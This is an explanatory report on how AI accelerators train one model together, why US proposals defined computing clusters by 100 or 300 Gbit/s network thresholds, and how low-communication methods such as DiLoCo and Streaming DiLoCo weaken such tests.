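# Deciding which AI accelerators are training together when training needs little communication

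## How accelerators train one model together, and what a coupling criterion must decide

A large AI model is trained in a single computation that runs on many accelerators at once. Accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Training a leading model may take tens of thousands of them for months. Under many proposals to regulate such training, a developer whose accelerators exceed some total computing power would have to report them, obtain a licence or stop. To calculate that total, regulators need to know which accelerators belong to the same cluster. A company with two buildings full of accelerators may have one cluster or two. A coupling criterion is a test that decides whether two sets of accelerators count as one training unit.

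Several US drafts have used the speed of the network between the machines as that test, with a threshold of 100 or 300 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). This is reasonable if joint training always needs a very fast link, but newer methods such as DiLoCo, in which distant groups of accelerators train alone for many steps between exchanges, work over far slower ones. How much this weakens a speed test depends on what accelerators send each other during training, and how often.

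### One training step

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. Training adjusts these numbers in steps. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial, divides a step into four phases. In the forward pass, the model takes in a portion of text, cut into tokens of about three quarters of an English word each, and predicts the next token at every position. A score called the loss measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which has a number for each parameter indicating how the loss would change if that parameter changed. The accelerators usually repeat both passes on several portions of text and add up the gradients. Finally, the weight update shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One step typically processes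 between one and ten million tokens, which together are called the batch.

The gradient contains one number per parameter, so it is roughly as large as the model. The steps run one after another because each starts from the weights the previous one produced, and an accelerator must wait until it receives those weights.

No single accelerator can train a large model. At 2 bytes per parameter, a model of 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes (GB). Training needs perhaps four to ten times that much memory, but one high-end accelerator holds tens or at most hundreds of gigabytes. Training on one accelerator would also take too long. Avesani and colleagues roughly estimate that one GPU would need more than three years to train even a model of 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

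### Dividing the work

Data parallelism copies the model and divides the text. Each full copy, or replica, processes its own share of the batch and computes its own gradient. The replicas then combine their gradients through an all-reduce, an operation that sums the gradients and returns the total to every replica. Because every replica applies the same total to the same weights, the replicas stay identical. Training is synchronous when all replicas do this at every step.

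Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. With 96 layers and eight GPUs, each GPU can hold twelve. The first GPU computes its layers and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to the next. In the backward pass, gradients travel the other way, so each GPU communicates only with its neighbours. To keep the later GPUs from idling, engineers split the batch into micro-batches that pass through the GPUs one after another, each requiring its own transfers. The size of a transfer depends on how much text the micro-batch contains and on the model's width (how many numbers represent each token), not directly on the parameter count. In large models, a single transfer often exceeds 32 megabytes (MB), according to *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025).

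Tensor parallelism splits the individual matrix multiplications within each layer across accelerators. Each accelerator has only partial results for a layer until it exchanges them with the others, which takes about two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass.

Avesani and colleagues work out the traffic of all three methods for a small model of 128 million parameters on eight GPUs:

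| Method | What crosses the network | Size | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradient of the whole model | 256 MB | Once per training step |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations one way, their gradients the other | 50 MB each way between neighbours | Once in a 240-millisecond forward pass, once in a 480-millisecond backward pass |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results within a layer | 50 MB | Every 1.5 milliseconds going forward, every 3 going backward |

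The last row shows why tensor parallelism stays local. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometre through optical fibre, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, so a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 km. That is longer than the interval between two tensor-parallel exchanges, and extra bandwidth would not shorten the delay. Engineers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism within one server or a similarly closely connected group, and use pipeline and data parallelism between servers.

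Real training runs combine these methods. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) add a fourth method, expert parallelism, which places different sub-networks of a model on different accelerators, and argue that these four are the only possible ones. A site here means a group of accelerators with fast links inside it and slower links to other groups. Data parallelism is the simplest method to use between distant sites, and Epoch AI uses it in its design for a training run across 23 data centres.

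### How much synchronous data parallelism sends

Suppose that M sites each hold a replica, and that the gradient takes up G bytes. With an efficient all-reduce, each site sends in every step

2 × (M − 1)/M × G bytes.

An example with two sites shows where this comes from. Each site splits its gradient in half. Site A sends its second half to site B, and site B sends its first half to site A. Site A then adds the two first halves, and site B adds the two second halves. Each sends its result to the other, so both have the complete sum. Each site has sent half a gradient twice, for a total of G.

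With more sites, the pieces are smaller and are passed around a ring, first to add up the sites' contributions and then to distribute the totals. The factor in front of G is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight, and it never reaches 2. If every site instead sent its whole gradient to every other site, eight sites would each send 7G. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive the formula as a minimum for this kind of exchange, but note that network switches that do some of the adding can cut the load on the GPUs by about half.

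For a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 bytes for each number in the gradient, G is 200 GB, or 1,600 gigabits. If two sites train synchronously and complete a step every 5 seconds, each must send 320 Gbit/s in each direction. With eight sites, each would have to send 560 Gbit/s. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 60 megabits per second as a typical consumer upload speed. At that speed, sending a single step's gradient would take more than seven hours.

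The 320 Gbit/s is an average, and it assumes that the transfer can fill the whole step. In practice, much of the gradient does not exist until the backward pass is well under way, so either the link must be faster than the average or the accelerators must wait. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) quantifies this trade-off for a model of 5 billion parameters, two data centres and 5 seconds of computation per step. The formula gives 16 Gbit/s for this case. The paper reports 17 Gbit/s if the accelerators may spend half their time waiting, 37 if they must compute 90% of the time, and 49 for 99%. Multiplied by twenty to match the larger model, the range is 340 to 980 Gbit/s. Simulations of a model with 100 billion parameters give similar figures. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) gives about 300 Gbit/s for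 ordinary data parallelism at 95% utilization, and *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025), which follows the same simulation method, reports 471.5. A few hundred gigabits per second is a fair summary for a model of this size, and the estimates differ too much to justify a more precise figure.

The required network speed also depends on every input. Halving the bytes per number halves it, and shortening the step from 5 seconds to 1 raises it fivefold, to 1,600 Gbit/s. Epoch AI's hypothetical run, with 72 trillion parameters and a quarter of a second allowed for each exchange, needs about 6 million Gbit/s between neighbouring sites, while the model of 5 billion parameters needs a few tens of Gbit/s. All of these are synchronous training of one model, which is about as tightly coupled as data parallelism gets. No single network speed is characteristic of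 such training, even before considering local-update training, in which replicas take many steps alone between exchanges.

If the two sites used pipeline parallelism instead, with a single cut through the model, they would send one activation vector forward and one gradient vector back for each token, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula. With a width of 10,000 numbers, which they call typical of large language models, and a batch of one to ten million tokens, each site would send 20 to 200 GB per step, or 32 to 320 Gbit/s if a step takes 5 seconds. Low traffic is therefore poor evidence of loose coupling, because two sites that hold different halves of one model, neither able to train anything without the other, might send a tenth as much as two sites with a full replica each.

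### What the hardware could do and what it does

A coupling criterion could measure link capacity, latency, the traffic a link actually carries, or the job the accelerators run, and these are easy to confuse.

Link capacity is the most data a connection can carry per second. Latency is the delay before data sent from one end arrives at the other, and over long distances it depends mostly on the length of the fibre. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) gives the minimum time for one all-reduce as the data to be sent divided by the capacity, plus the latency. In the running example, with the 10 milliseconds of latency that the paper assigns to an illustrative slow network, the transfer takes 5 seconds and latency adds 0.2%. Even in Epoch AI's 4,800 km network, latency accounts for only 24 of the roughly 220 milliseconds an exchange takes. A latency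 test would therefore identify groups close enough for tensor parallelism but miss data parallelism between cities.

Traffic is the data that passes over the link in a given period. It can be far below capacity, and its measured rate depends on the period. Avesani and colleagues describe training traffic as bursts that approach the full speed of the link, with near silence while the accelerators compute. If the two sites in the running example had a 1,600 Gbit/s link, the gradient could cross in one second out of every five. For the same training run, an instrument that recorded the peak would report 1,600 Gbit/s, and one that averaged over a minute would report 320 Gbit/s. A rule based on traffic therefore has to fix the averaging period as well as the rate. It also can't identify the content from volume alone, since the 200 GB could equally be a gradient or a saved copy of a model on its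 way to storage.

Accelerators at two sites are working on the same job if they are updating the same model. Two companies that rent adjoining halves of a data centre may have identical equipment and an excellent connection between them, yet run unrelated jobs.

Capacity and latency describe what hardware could do and stay the same when the machines are idle, while traffic and job describe what it is doing, which can change within the hour. A regulator can therefore classify a data centre by capacity from the building plans, before any chips are installed. Classifying it by traffic or job is possible only once something is running, and the classification may lapse when the run ends.

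### Why regulators need the boundary

Compute rules come in two main forms. Some limit the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a model. The theory behind these limits, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) explains, is that computation is a rough proxy for what the model can do. Other rules limit how fast a cluster can calculate, in operations per second (FLOP/s). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds numerical thresholds in four of them. The proposal it lists under Aguirre would require licensing or monitoring for clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s and prohibit those above 10^20. The one listed under Miotti sets both thresholds ten times lower. Another, listed under Scher, begins regulation at 16 NVIDIA H100 accelerators.

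Suppose two sites each have a capacity of 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is about 30,000 H100s per site at the chip's theoretical peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Each site falls under Aguirre's upper limit if the two count as separate clusters, but if they count as one cluster, their combined 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s exceeds it. The coupling criterion alone therefore decides whether the installation is legal. Limits on total operations have the same weakness, since leaving out one of two equal sites halves the computation counted for the model.

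The United States has had a rule of this type. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reporting on large clusters, which it defined by both computing speed (10^20 operations per second) and networking speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the order relied on cloud companies to identify and report the relevant activity, and that existing regulation has no independent technical way to confirm that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

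Attestation is meant to supply such a means. The hardware itself proves its configuration to an outsider, for instance with a cryptographic signature that the owner cannot forge. But each chip can prove only its own configuration, so valid signatures from 10,000 chips give no information about a 10,001st. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that reported measurements of training are complete only if the verifier also knows how the cluster was configured and which devices belonged to it. The paper also considers building the boundary into the hardware, either as fixed pods of chips with fast links inside and severely limited links outside, or as an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or their total bandwidth. Both designs assume, as the paper states, that training frontier systems with current techniques requires high-bandwidth connections.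 If that assumption weakens, a pod may no longer match the set of chips training a model.

Ownership also doesn't determine which accelerators are training together, because accelerators with many owners can work on one model and a single cloud company can run thousands of unrelated jobs. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, where one organization coordinates several distant sites, from decentralised training, where a community contributes machines and no central body is in charge. Legal responsibility for a cluster is a separate question from which chips are in it.

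### Three standards for a criterion

A good criterion should include joint training, which in the cases so far means that one site's computation changes the weights the other site goes on to train. Synchronous data parallelism clearly qualifies, as does a model whose layers are split between two sites. Some newer arrangements are harder to classify, such as training parts of a model separately and assembling them at the end. A speed threshold of 100 Gbit/s would miss the synchronous run with 5 billion parameters, which needs at most about 50 Gbit/s. This may not matter for small models, but it shows that speed reflects how much data the sites exchange, and only indirectly whether they exchange any.

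The criterion should also exclude unrelated work. A test based on network capacity does this badly, because data centres install fast networks for many reasons and share them among many customers. If a hospital's image analysis and a start-up's chatbot ran on rented machines in the same building, a test that joins everything behind a fast enough link would group them together. A test based on traffic works somewhat better because unrelated tenants exchange little data, though a large backup between two sites could still look like coupling on a simple meter. A test based on the job itself would exclude both cases by definition.

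The remaining standard is whether an outsider can check the result, and it roughly reverses that order. An inspector can count network ports and read the switches' specifications. A meter can count the bytes crossing a link without reading them, but every link that matters needs one. Establishing what job the accelerators run requires access to the software, trustworthy logs or some form of attestation, and developers have commercial reasons to refuse the first two.

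How to weigh the standards depends on the consequences of counting accelerators as one cluster. If the consequence is paperwork, including too many accelerators does little harm, and a crude capacity test may be good enough. If the consequence is a ban or a forced shutdown, joining two unrelated clusters does real harm, and treating two halves of one training run as separate defeats the purpose of the limit. A single definition of "cluster" used for both kinds of rule will probably suit one of them badly.

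## The 100 and 300 Gbit/s cluster definitions in US proposals

Three US texts from 2023 and 2024, none of which is in force, define a computing cluster partly by its network speed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came first and set a threshold of 100 Gbit/s. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of very large AI models, used most of the order's wording. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that raised the threshold to 300 Gbit/s. All three also set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second for total computing power.

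### Three definitions side by side

The executive order (Federal Register, 2023) told the Secretary of Commerce to define the clusters that companies would have to report, and supplied a definition to use in the meantime. The other two definitions are similar. California's appears in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a database copy of the bill, and the Commerce Department's appears in the Federal Register (2024).

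| | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 | Commerce proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A single data centre | No condition | No condition |
| Connection | "Transitively connected by data center networking" | Same words | Same words |
| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Theoretical maximum computing power | 10^20 operations per second | At least 10^20 | Over 10^20, "without sparsity" |
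| Main duty | Report the cluster's existence, location and computing power | Check the identity and plans of large customers | Notify Commerce every quarter, including plans for the next six months |

The words "without sparsity" roughly double the number of chips needed to reach the threshold. *The AI Executive Order*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the order's threshold at around 50,000 NVIDIA H100s, rating each chip at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. That rating assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero if the zeros follow a fixed pattern. Ordinary training makes little use of it. Without sparsity, an H100 performs about half as many operations per second, and the threshold rises to roughly 101,000 chips.

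Numerical precision matters just as much, and none of the three definitions specifies it. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a regulator who counted 8-bit operations would again put the threshold at about 50,000 chips, even under the Commerce wording. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading system of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, used 200,000 AI chips. If all had been H100s, Colossus would have had about twice the threshold performance at 16 bits.

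The duties were fairly light. The order required only a report, while SB 1047 placed duties on operators who rent out clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator had to record who the customer was and how they paid, assess whether they intended to train such a model, keep records for seven years and be able to shut the customer's work down promptly. The cluster definition seems to have drawn little objection from California legislators. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, gives the same figures as the final text, although legislators rewrote much of the rest of the bill.

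The executive order also used its definition to help identify models that could aid cyberattacks. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained such models. Until Commerce worked out which models those were, the order presumed the capability in any model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that fit the definition. The definition was meant for counting hardware and is a poor test of what a model can do, because a model that fell under the presumption when trained in one very large data centre would escape it if trained across two.

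All three texts failed for political reasons that had little to do with networks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, according to CounselStack's notes to the US Code. Another order that month required officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). The Commerce rule, which cited the revoked order as part of its legal authority, was still only a proposal.

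### What "transitively connected" means

None of the texts explains the phrase. In mathematics, a relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Applied to machines, this presumably means that if fast enough connections join A to B and B to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even if no cable runs directly between them. An inspector could apply the test by drawing each machine as a point and each connection above the threshold as a line, then counting each group of points connected by lines, directly or through other points, as one cluster.

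A definition for data centres needs to count indirect connections, because servers seldom have cables running directly to one another. They plug into switches, which plug into other switches, so a test that counted only direct connections between servers would find almost no clusters.

But transitivity also means that a single connection can merge two groups of any size. A typical H100 server has one 400 Gbit/s network port per GPU, so the ports at a site with 60,000 H100s have a total capacity of 24 million Gbit/s. One 400 Gbit/s connection to a second site of the same size has only a sixty-thousandth of that capacity. It would still make the two sites one cluster under SB 1047 or the Commerce proposal, provided that it counts as data centre networking, because the definitions do not require more capacity for larger groups of machines.

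Transitivity also has no natural stopping point. If site A has a fast link to site B, and B has one to site C, all three merge into one cluster. Taken literally, this might make a well-connected region with many data centres and many owners a single cluster. The executive order avoids this by limiting a cluster to one data centre, though it is unclear whether a campus of several buildings counts as one data centre or several. The other two texts have no such limit, and their definitions do not require a common owner. The drafters may have relied on the duties to supply a limit, since these apply only to a person who possesses or operates a cluster.

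### A port, a machine or a link between sites?

It is also unclear what has to be faster than 100 or 300 Gbit/s. The figure could apply to each network port, to all of one machine's ports combined, or to the whole connection between two groups of machines.

Standard network port speeds include 100, 200 and 400 Gbit/s. If the thresholds apply to each port, the 400 Gbit/s ports on H100 servers exceed both. The 200 Gbit/s ports common on servers with the A100, NVIDIA's previous chip, exceed only the lower one. A 100 Gbit/s port meets neither, because the texts require more than 100 Gbit/s. If the thresholds apply to each machine, a server with four 100 Gbit/s ports exceeds both, with a total of 400 Gbit/s.

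The difference is larger for links between sites. Sixteen optical channels of 100 Gbit/s each between two data centres would carry 1,600 Gbit/s in total, which is what two sites need to train a model with 100 billion parameters synchronously at one step per second. This connection would not make the sites one cluster if the thresholds apply to each port, but it would be more than five times the Commerce threshold if the capacities are added together.

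For equipment inside a data centre, the port reading is probably the natural one, since manufacturers sell and describe switches by port speed. Between sites, total capacity makes more sense. A lawyer could also argue that "data center networking" covers only the equipment inside a data centre and excludes the long-distance fibre between two of them. This doesn't matter under the executive order, which treats machines in different data centres as separate clusters anyway. The two later texts removed the location condition, which would have had little effect on distant sites if such fibre didn't count. This suggests that the drafters meant to include the fibre, but neither text confirms it.

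### Two worked cases

Two sites with 60,000 H100s each and a 10 Gbit/s link between them would count as two clusters under all three definitions. At 16-bit precision and without sparsity, each site has a theoretical maximum of about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, which is below the reporting threshold of 10^20. Together they have about 1.2 × 10^20, but neither would have to be reported, whether or not they are training one model together.

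In the second case, one building holds 120,000 H100s on a single network with 400 Gbit/s ports. A drug company rents half the machines and a film studio rents the other half, and the two companies exchange no data. Under all three definitions, the H100s form one cluster above the threshold.

The table adds two faster links to the first case. It is based on the assumptions that a link between sites counts as data centre networking and that the threshold applies to the link's total capacity.

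| Case | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 | Commerce proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sites, 10 Gbit/s link, one joint training run | Two clusters | Two clusters | Two clusters |
| Two sites, 200 Gbit/s link | Two clusters | One cluster | Two clusters |
| Two sites, 400 Gbit/s link | Two clusters | One cluster | One cluster |
| One building, two unrelated jobs | One cluster | One cluster | One cluster |

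The result in the first row is quite reasonable if the sites have to train synchronously. A 10 Gbit/s link needs 160 seconds to carry the 200 GB gradient of a model with 100 billion parameters. No developer would accept that delay at every training step, so two sites with this link would in practice work separately. But if they needed to exchange that amount only once an hour, the transfer would take less than 5% of the time, and the definition would treat two halves of a working training system as separate clusters.

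The Commerce proposal also required companies to notify the department of any training run that used more than 10^26 operations, and it defined a training run without regard to location or network speed. Running at their theoretical maximum, the two sites would together pass 10^26 operations in about ten days. Real training is slower, but the run would still become reportable within weeks. Commerce would then know about the model, although neither site would be on its list of large clusters. Rules that count computation per model also have to define what counts as one model, which is difficult.

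The two thresholds don't fit together especially well even for a single cluster. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a comment for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Chaudhry (2024) calculates that a cluster exactly at the 10^20 threshold could perform 10^26 operations in 11 days. Chaudhry suggests that 10^19 may be more appropriate, since a cluster of that size would need about three months. With that threshold, each of the two sites in the example would be reportable by itself, whatever the speed of the link between them. Lowering the size threshold therefore partly compensates for a weak coupling criterion, but it leads to more reports and works only as long as the separate pieces are still large.

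The last row's answer of one cluster is right if the definition is meant to record what the hardware could do, but not if it is meant to show which chips are training together, since the drug company and the film studio plainly are not. Commerce wrote that it wanted to know which companies had "the computing hardware necessary" to develop advanced models, and the building's owner has it. When the leases end, all 120,000 chips could work on one model without any new cables.

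SB 1047 dealt sensibly with unrelated customers sharing a large cluster by requiring checks only on those who used enough computing power to train a covered model. Before 2027 such a model generally had to take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A customer with 500 H100s would need over six years at the theoretical maximum to perform that many operations, while the drug company with 60,000 would need about 20 days. The network test identified which buildings to watch, and each customer's own use then determined whether that customer had to be checked. Including too many sites in the first stage therefore does little harm, but if a site is left out, its customers are never checked.

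### Why 300?

Commerce gave no reason for the change. It listed the new figure among "updated collection parameters" in its notice and invited comments on it. *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), a summary by another law firm, Mayer Brown, notes that the threshold is higher than the order's but doesn't explain why either.

Several organizations that commented on the proposal did not discuss the 300 Gbit/s figure. The trade associations SIIA (2024) and CCIA asked for consistent methods of counting computation and for less frequent reports, and did not mention network speed. MIRI (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, discussed how the thresholds for training computation might have to change over time. Chaudhry proposed a national registry of large groups of chips and used the executive order's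 definition for it, including the single data centre and 100 Gbit/s criteria.

Standard port speeds may explain the change from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. A threshold of "over 100" excludes the 100 Gbit/s ports found in many ordinary data centres. A threshold of 300 falls between the 200 Gbit/s ports of the A100 generation and the 400 Gbit/s ports of the H100 generation, so Commerce may have wanted to single out the newest AI systems, though this is a guess. If it is right, the change would have made little difference inside data centres, because it takes about 320,000 A100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits. It would have mattered mostly for links between sites, where the higher threshold separates some pairs of sites that SB 1047 would have counted as one cluster.

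### Bandwidth limits on the chips themselves

By then the United States had already tried and abandoned a bandwidth threshold in its export controls. The October 2022 rules restricted sales to China of chips that combined high processing performance with the ability to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second (4,800 Gbit/s) with other chips. That figure was the total for all of a single chip's inputs and outputs in both directions, whereas the cluster definitions apply to a whole installation. Both were based on a similar idea, that a chip is most useful for training large models if it can communicate quickly with many others.

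NVIDIA's A100 reached both limits. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged only 400 GB/s, so the rule did not cover it. In October 2023 Commerce removed the bandwidth condition. The new rule was based on a chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to its area. Commerce said the revision was meant to close loopholes, and the second measure to prevent future workarounds. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) responds to this revision.

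The executive order appeared less than two weeks later and also had a bandwidth condition. Morrison Foerster expected at once that some companies would build clusters just below the new thresholds, as NVIDIA had done with its chips. But companies had less reason to do this with clusters. A chip designer who reduces bandwidth loses a little performance but keeps a large market. The owner of a cluster in 2023 would only have avoided a reporting duty, and a slow network would have made the cluster much worse at training. Still, the cluster definitions have the same structure that failed in the export rule. A system must meet every condition, so it falls outside the definition if it fails just one, even if its computing power stays the same.

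*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024), a proposal from the US research organization RAND, uses bandwidth differently. It describes a "fixed set", an approved group of chips that can communicate at high speed with each other but not with chips outside the group. This is the same idea as the fixed pods described earlier. A government could then allow exports of chips that would otherwise need a licence, on the theory that buyers could not combine many small sets into one large training cluster.

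With a fixed set, the hardware enforces the boundary, so nobody has to work out afterwards which machines belong together. This removes the uncertainty about ports, machines and fibre. Like the pods, a fixed set does not address the 10 Gbit/s case. It is also harder to correct than a reporting rule, whose threshold a regulator can revise, because a limit built into chips may last as long as the chips.

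### Definitions without a cluster

AI legislation need not include a definition of this kind. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office, which describes a 2026 draft, does not list "computing cluster" among the key terms. The list includes catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, and most of the other terms concern models and the companies that develop them. A law built on such terms can do without a coupling criterion for hardware, though it may need one if it measures a model by the computation that went into it. Some proposals elsewhere still use network speed, such as a draft treaty that includes 25 Gbit/s as one of several tests.

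### The case for a number

Network speed was a defensible choice for a reporting duty written in 2023 because it is simple and officials can check it from equipment records. MIRI's comment asked Commerce to collect the type and quantity of chips in each cluster and the specifications of the connections between them. Purchase orders and data sheets contain most of this information, and officials could compare it with suppliers' sales records without seeing anyone's code or data. The records would also remain useful if the definition changed, because the agency could use them to apply a different coupling criterion.

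The Gbit/s threshold can also be applied before a cluster exists, which mattered because the Commerce proposal asked about clusters that a company planned to acquire within six months. The proposal would have burdened few companies, as Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

The definitions suited the way developers trained large models at the time, mostly in synchronous runs within one data centre. The 100 and 300 Gbit/s thresholds are of the same order as the few hundred gigabits per second that two sites need to train a model with 100 billion parameters together. That is probably a coincidence, since the definitions take no account of the model's size or the length of a training step. It seems more likely that the number was meant to identify the fast networks that AI clusters have and most other data centres lack. Inside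 one building, that is a good way to find large AI clusters. SB 1047 and the Commerce proposal kept the number but dropped the requirement of a single data centre. The number then became the test of whether distant sites were training together, but the important quantities for that are how much data the sites need to exchange and how often.

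## DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo: how far the bandwidth requirement falls

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a method for training one language model at several sites that exchange data only once every few hundred steps. Researchers at Google DeepMind published it in 2023. Between exchanges, each site trains its own replica for H steps, called the synchronization interval. For two sites with a model of 100 billion parameters and 5-second steps, exchanging every 100 steps instead of every step reduces the average traffic from 320 Gbit/s to 3.2 Gbit/s. The original method reduces the required link capacity much less, because it sends everything in one burst while the accelerators wait. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, spreads out the burst and brings the required capacity close to the average traffic.

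### From local SGD to DiLoCo

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training rule, updates each weight by subtracting its gradient times a small number called the learning rate. In local SGD, several workers each apply this rule to their own copy of the model for H steps, then replace all the copies with their average. Setting H to 1 gives ordinary synchronous training, while setting it to the length of the whole run means the workers average only once, at the end. The best-known version, federated averaging, dates from 2017 and trains a model on many phones without collecting the users' data in one place.

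The copies drift apart between averages because each worker trains on different data. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, put a limit on this drift. The average squared distance between a worker's weights and the mean of all the workers is at most

4 × η² × G² × H²,

where η is the learning rate and G limits the size of the gradients. Doubling the interval can double the distance, and halving the learning rate halves it again. Stich proved that in a run of T steps on K workers, H can grow in proportion to √(T/K) without slowing progress in the long run. A run four times as long can therefore use an interval twice as long, but four times as many workers have to average twice as often.

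The proof covers convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a single bowl and the midpoint between two models has a loss no higher than the average of their two losses. Language models have no such guarantee, since the midpoint between two good models may have a higher loss than either. Only experiments could show whether long intervals work for them, and some early results were discouraging. In 2021, Ortiz and colleagues concluded from tests on image classifiers that local SGD ran into difficulties at scale.

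Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) got better results in *DiLoCo* with an interval of 500 steps. They changed both the rule each worker follows and the way the workers combine their copies.

### One round of DiLoCo

Every site starts a round with the same weights, θ. Site m then takes H inner steps on its own share of the text, using whatever fast parallel methods it likes internally. The inner optimizer is AdamW, the usual choice for language models, which adjusts each weight's step according to running averages of its past gradients and their squares. After H steps the site's weights have moved to θₘ, and the site computes its outer gradient:

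Δₘ = θ − θₘ

The outer gradient has one number per parameter, so it is as large as an ordinary gradient. It contains only the net movement over the whole round, and the sites never send the H separate gradients that produced it. An all-reduce then averages the outer gradients of all M sites:

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

If every site now subtracted Δ from θ, the result would be the plain average of the replicas, as in federated averaging. DiLoCo instead treats Δ as if it were a gradient and takes an outer step, using SGD with Nesterov momentum. This optimizer keeps a decaying sum, v, of past outer gradients. In its usual form, with the constants that worked best in the 2023 experiments, the outer step is

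v ← 0.9 × v + Δ

θ ← θ − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × v)

All sites then start the next round from the new θ.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92. In the first round, when v starts at zero, the outer step sets it to about 0.894, further than either site moved it. The outer step extends movement the sites share, while movements in opposite directions cancel out. Douillard and colleagues also tried plain averaging and Adam for the outer step, and both did worse.

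Each site keeps its own AdamW running averages and doesn't send them to the others. Sending them would triple the data, and it brought no significant improvement in the 2023 tests. The method needs about two-thirds more memory than synchronous training for weights and optimizer values, because each site also stores the last shared weights and the outer momentum.

Two sites running DiLoCo are training jointly by the standard used so far, because each site's computation changes the weights the other trains next. Synchronizing less often delays this influence but doesn't remove it.

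### Why the peak stays where it was

Each site sends as much per exchange as in synchronous training, but does so only once every H steps. If the gradient has size G and a step takes s seconds, the average traffic per site is

2 × (M − 1)/M × G / (H × s).

With two sites, 1,600 gigabits per synchronization, 100 steps between synchronizations (H = 100) and 5 seconds per step, the average bandwidth required is 3.2 Gbit/s. At the 2023 paper's interval of 500 steps, it would be 0.64 Gbit/s.

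These averages assume that the link can be used continuously. In the original DiLoCo it cannot, because each site sends all 1,600 gigabits at the end of the round and must wait for the result before continuing. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* notes that DiLoCo therefore reduces total communication by a factor of H without reducing the peak. On a 320 Gbit/s link, the exchange takes 5 seconds after every 500 seconds of computation, so the accelerators are idle 1% of the time. On a 3.2 Gbit/s link, the exchange takes 500 seconds, so they are idle half the time.

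To keep the accelerators computing for a share u of the time, the link in this example needs

3.2 × u / (1 − u) Gbit/s.

Accelerators need a 29 Gbit/s link to spend 90% of their time training rather than waiting, 61 Gbit/s for 95%, and 317 Gbit/s for 99%. A developer who accepts only 1% waiting time therefore needs a link about as fast as synchronous training requires, but uses it for only a few seconds every eight minutes.

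### How Streaming DiLoCo lowers the peak

Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronizes them in turn, applying the same equations as before to one fragment at a time. In the simulations by Douillard and colleagues, a model of 100 billion parameters has 108 layers, split into 36 fragments of three layers and about 44 gigabits each. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between its own synchronizations, but the schedule staggers them, so a fragment synchronizes every two or three steps. The total traffic does not change, but the largest single transfer is 36 times smaller.

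A site also no longer stops to wait. It sends a fragment's outer gradient, continues training and uses the result τ steps later. By then its own copy of the fragment has moved on, so the site blends the two versions:

new weights = α × local weights + (1 − α) × synchronized weights

With α = 1 the site would ignore the others, and with α = 0 it would discard its own last τ steps on that fragment. An even blend, α = 0.5, worked well. In a model of 500 million parameters, the loss rose by less than 0.2% for delays of up to ten steps. The researchers advise a limit of five, since longer delays save little more time.

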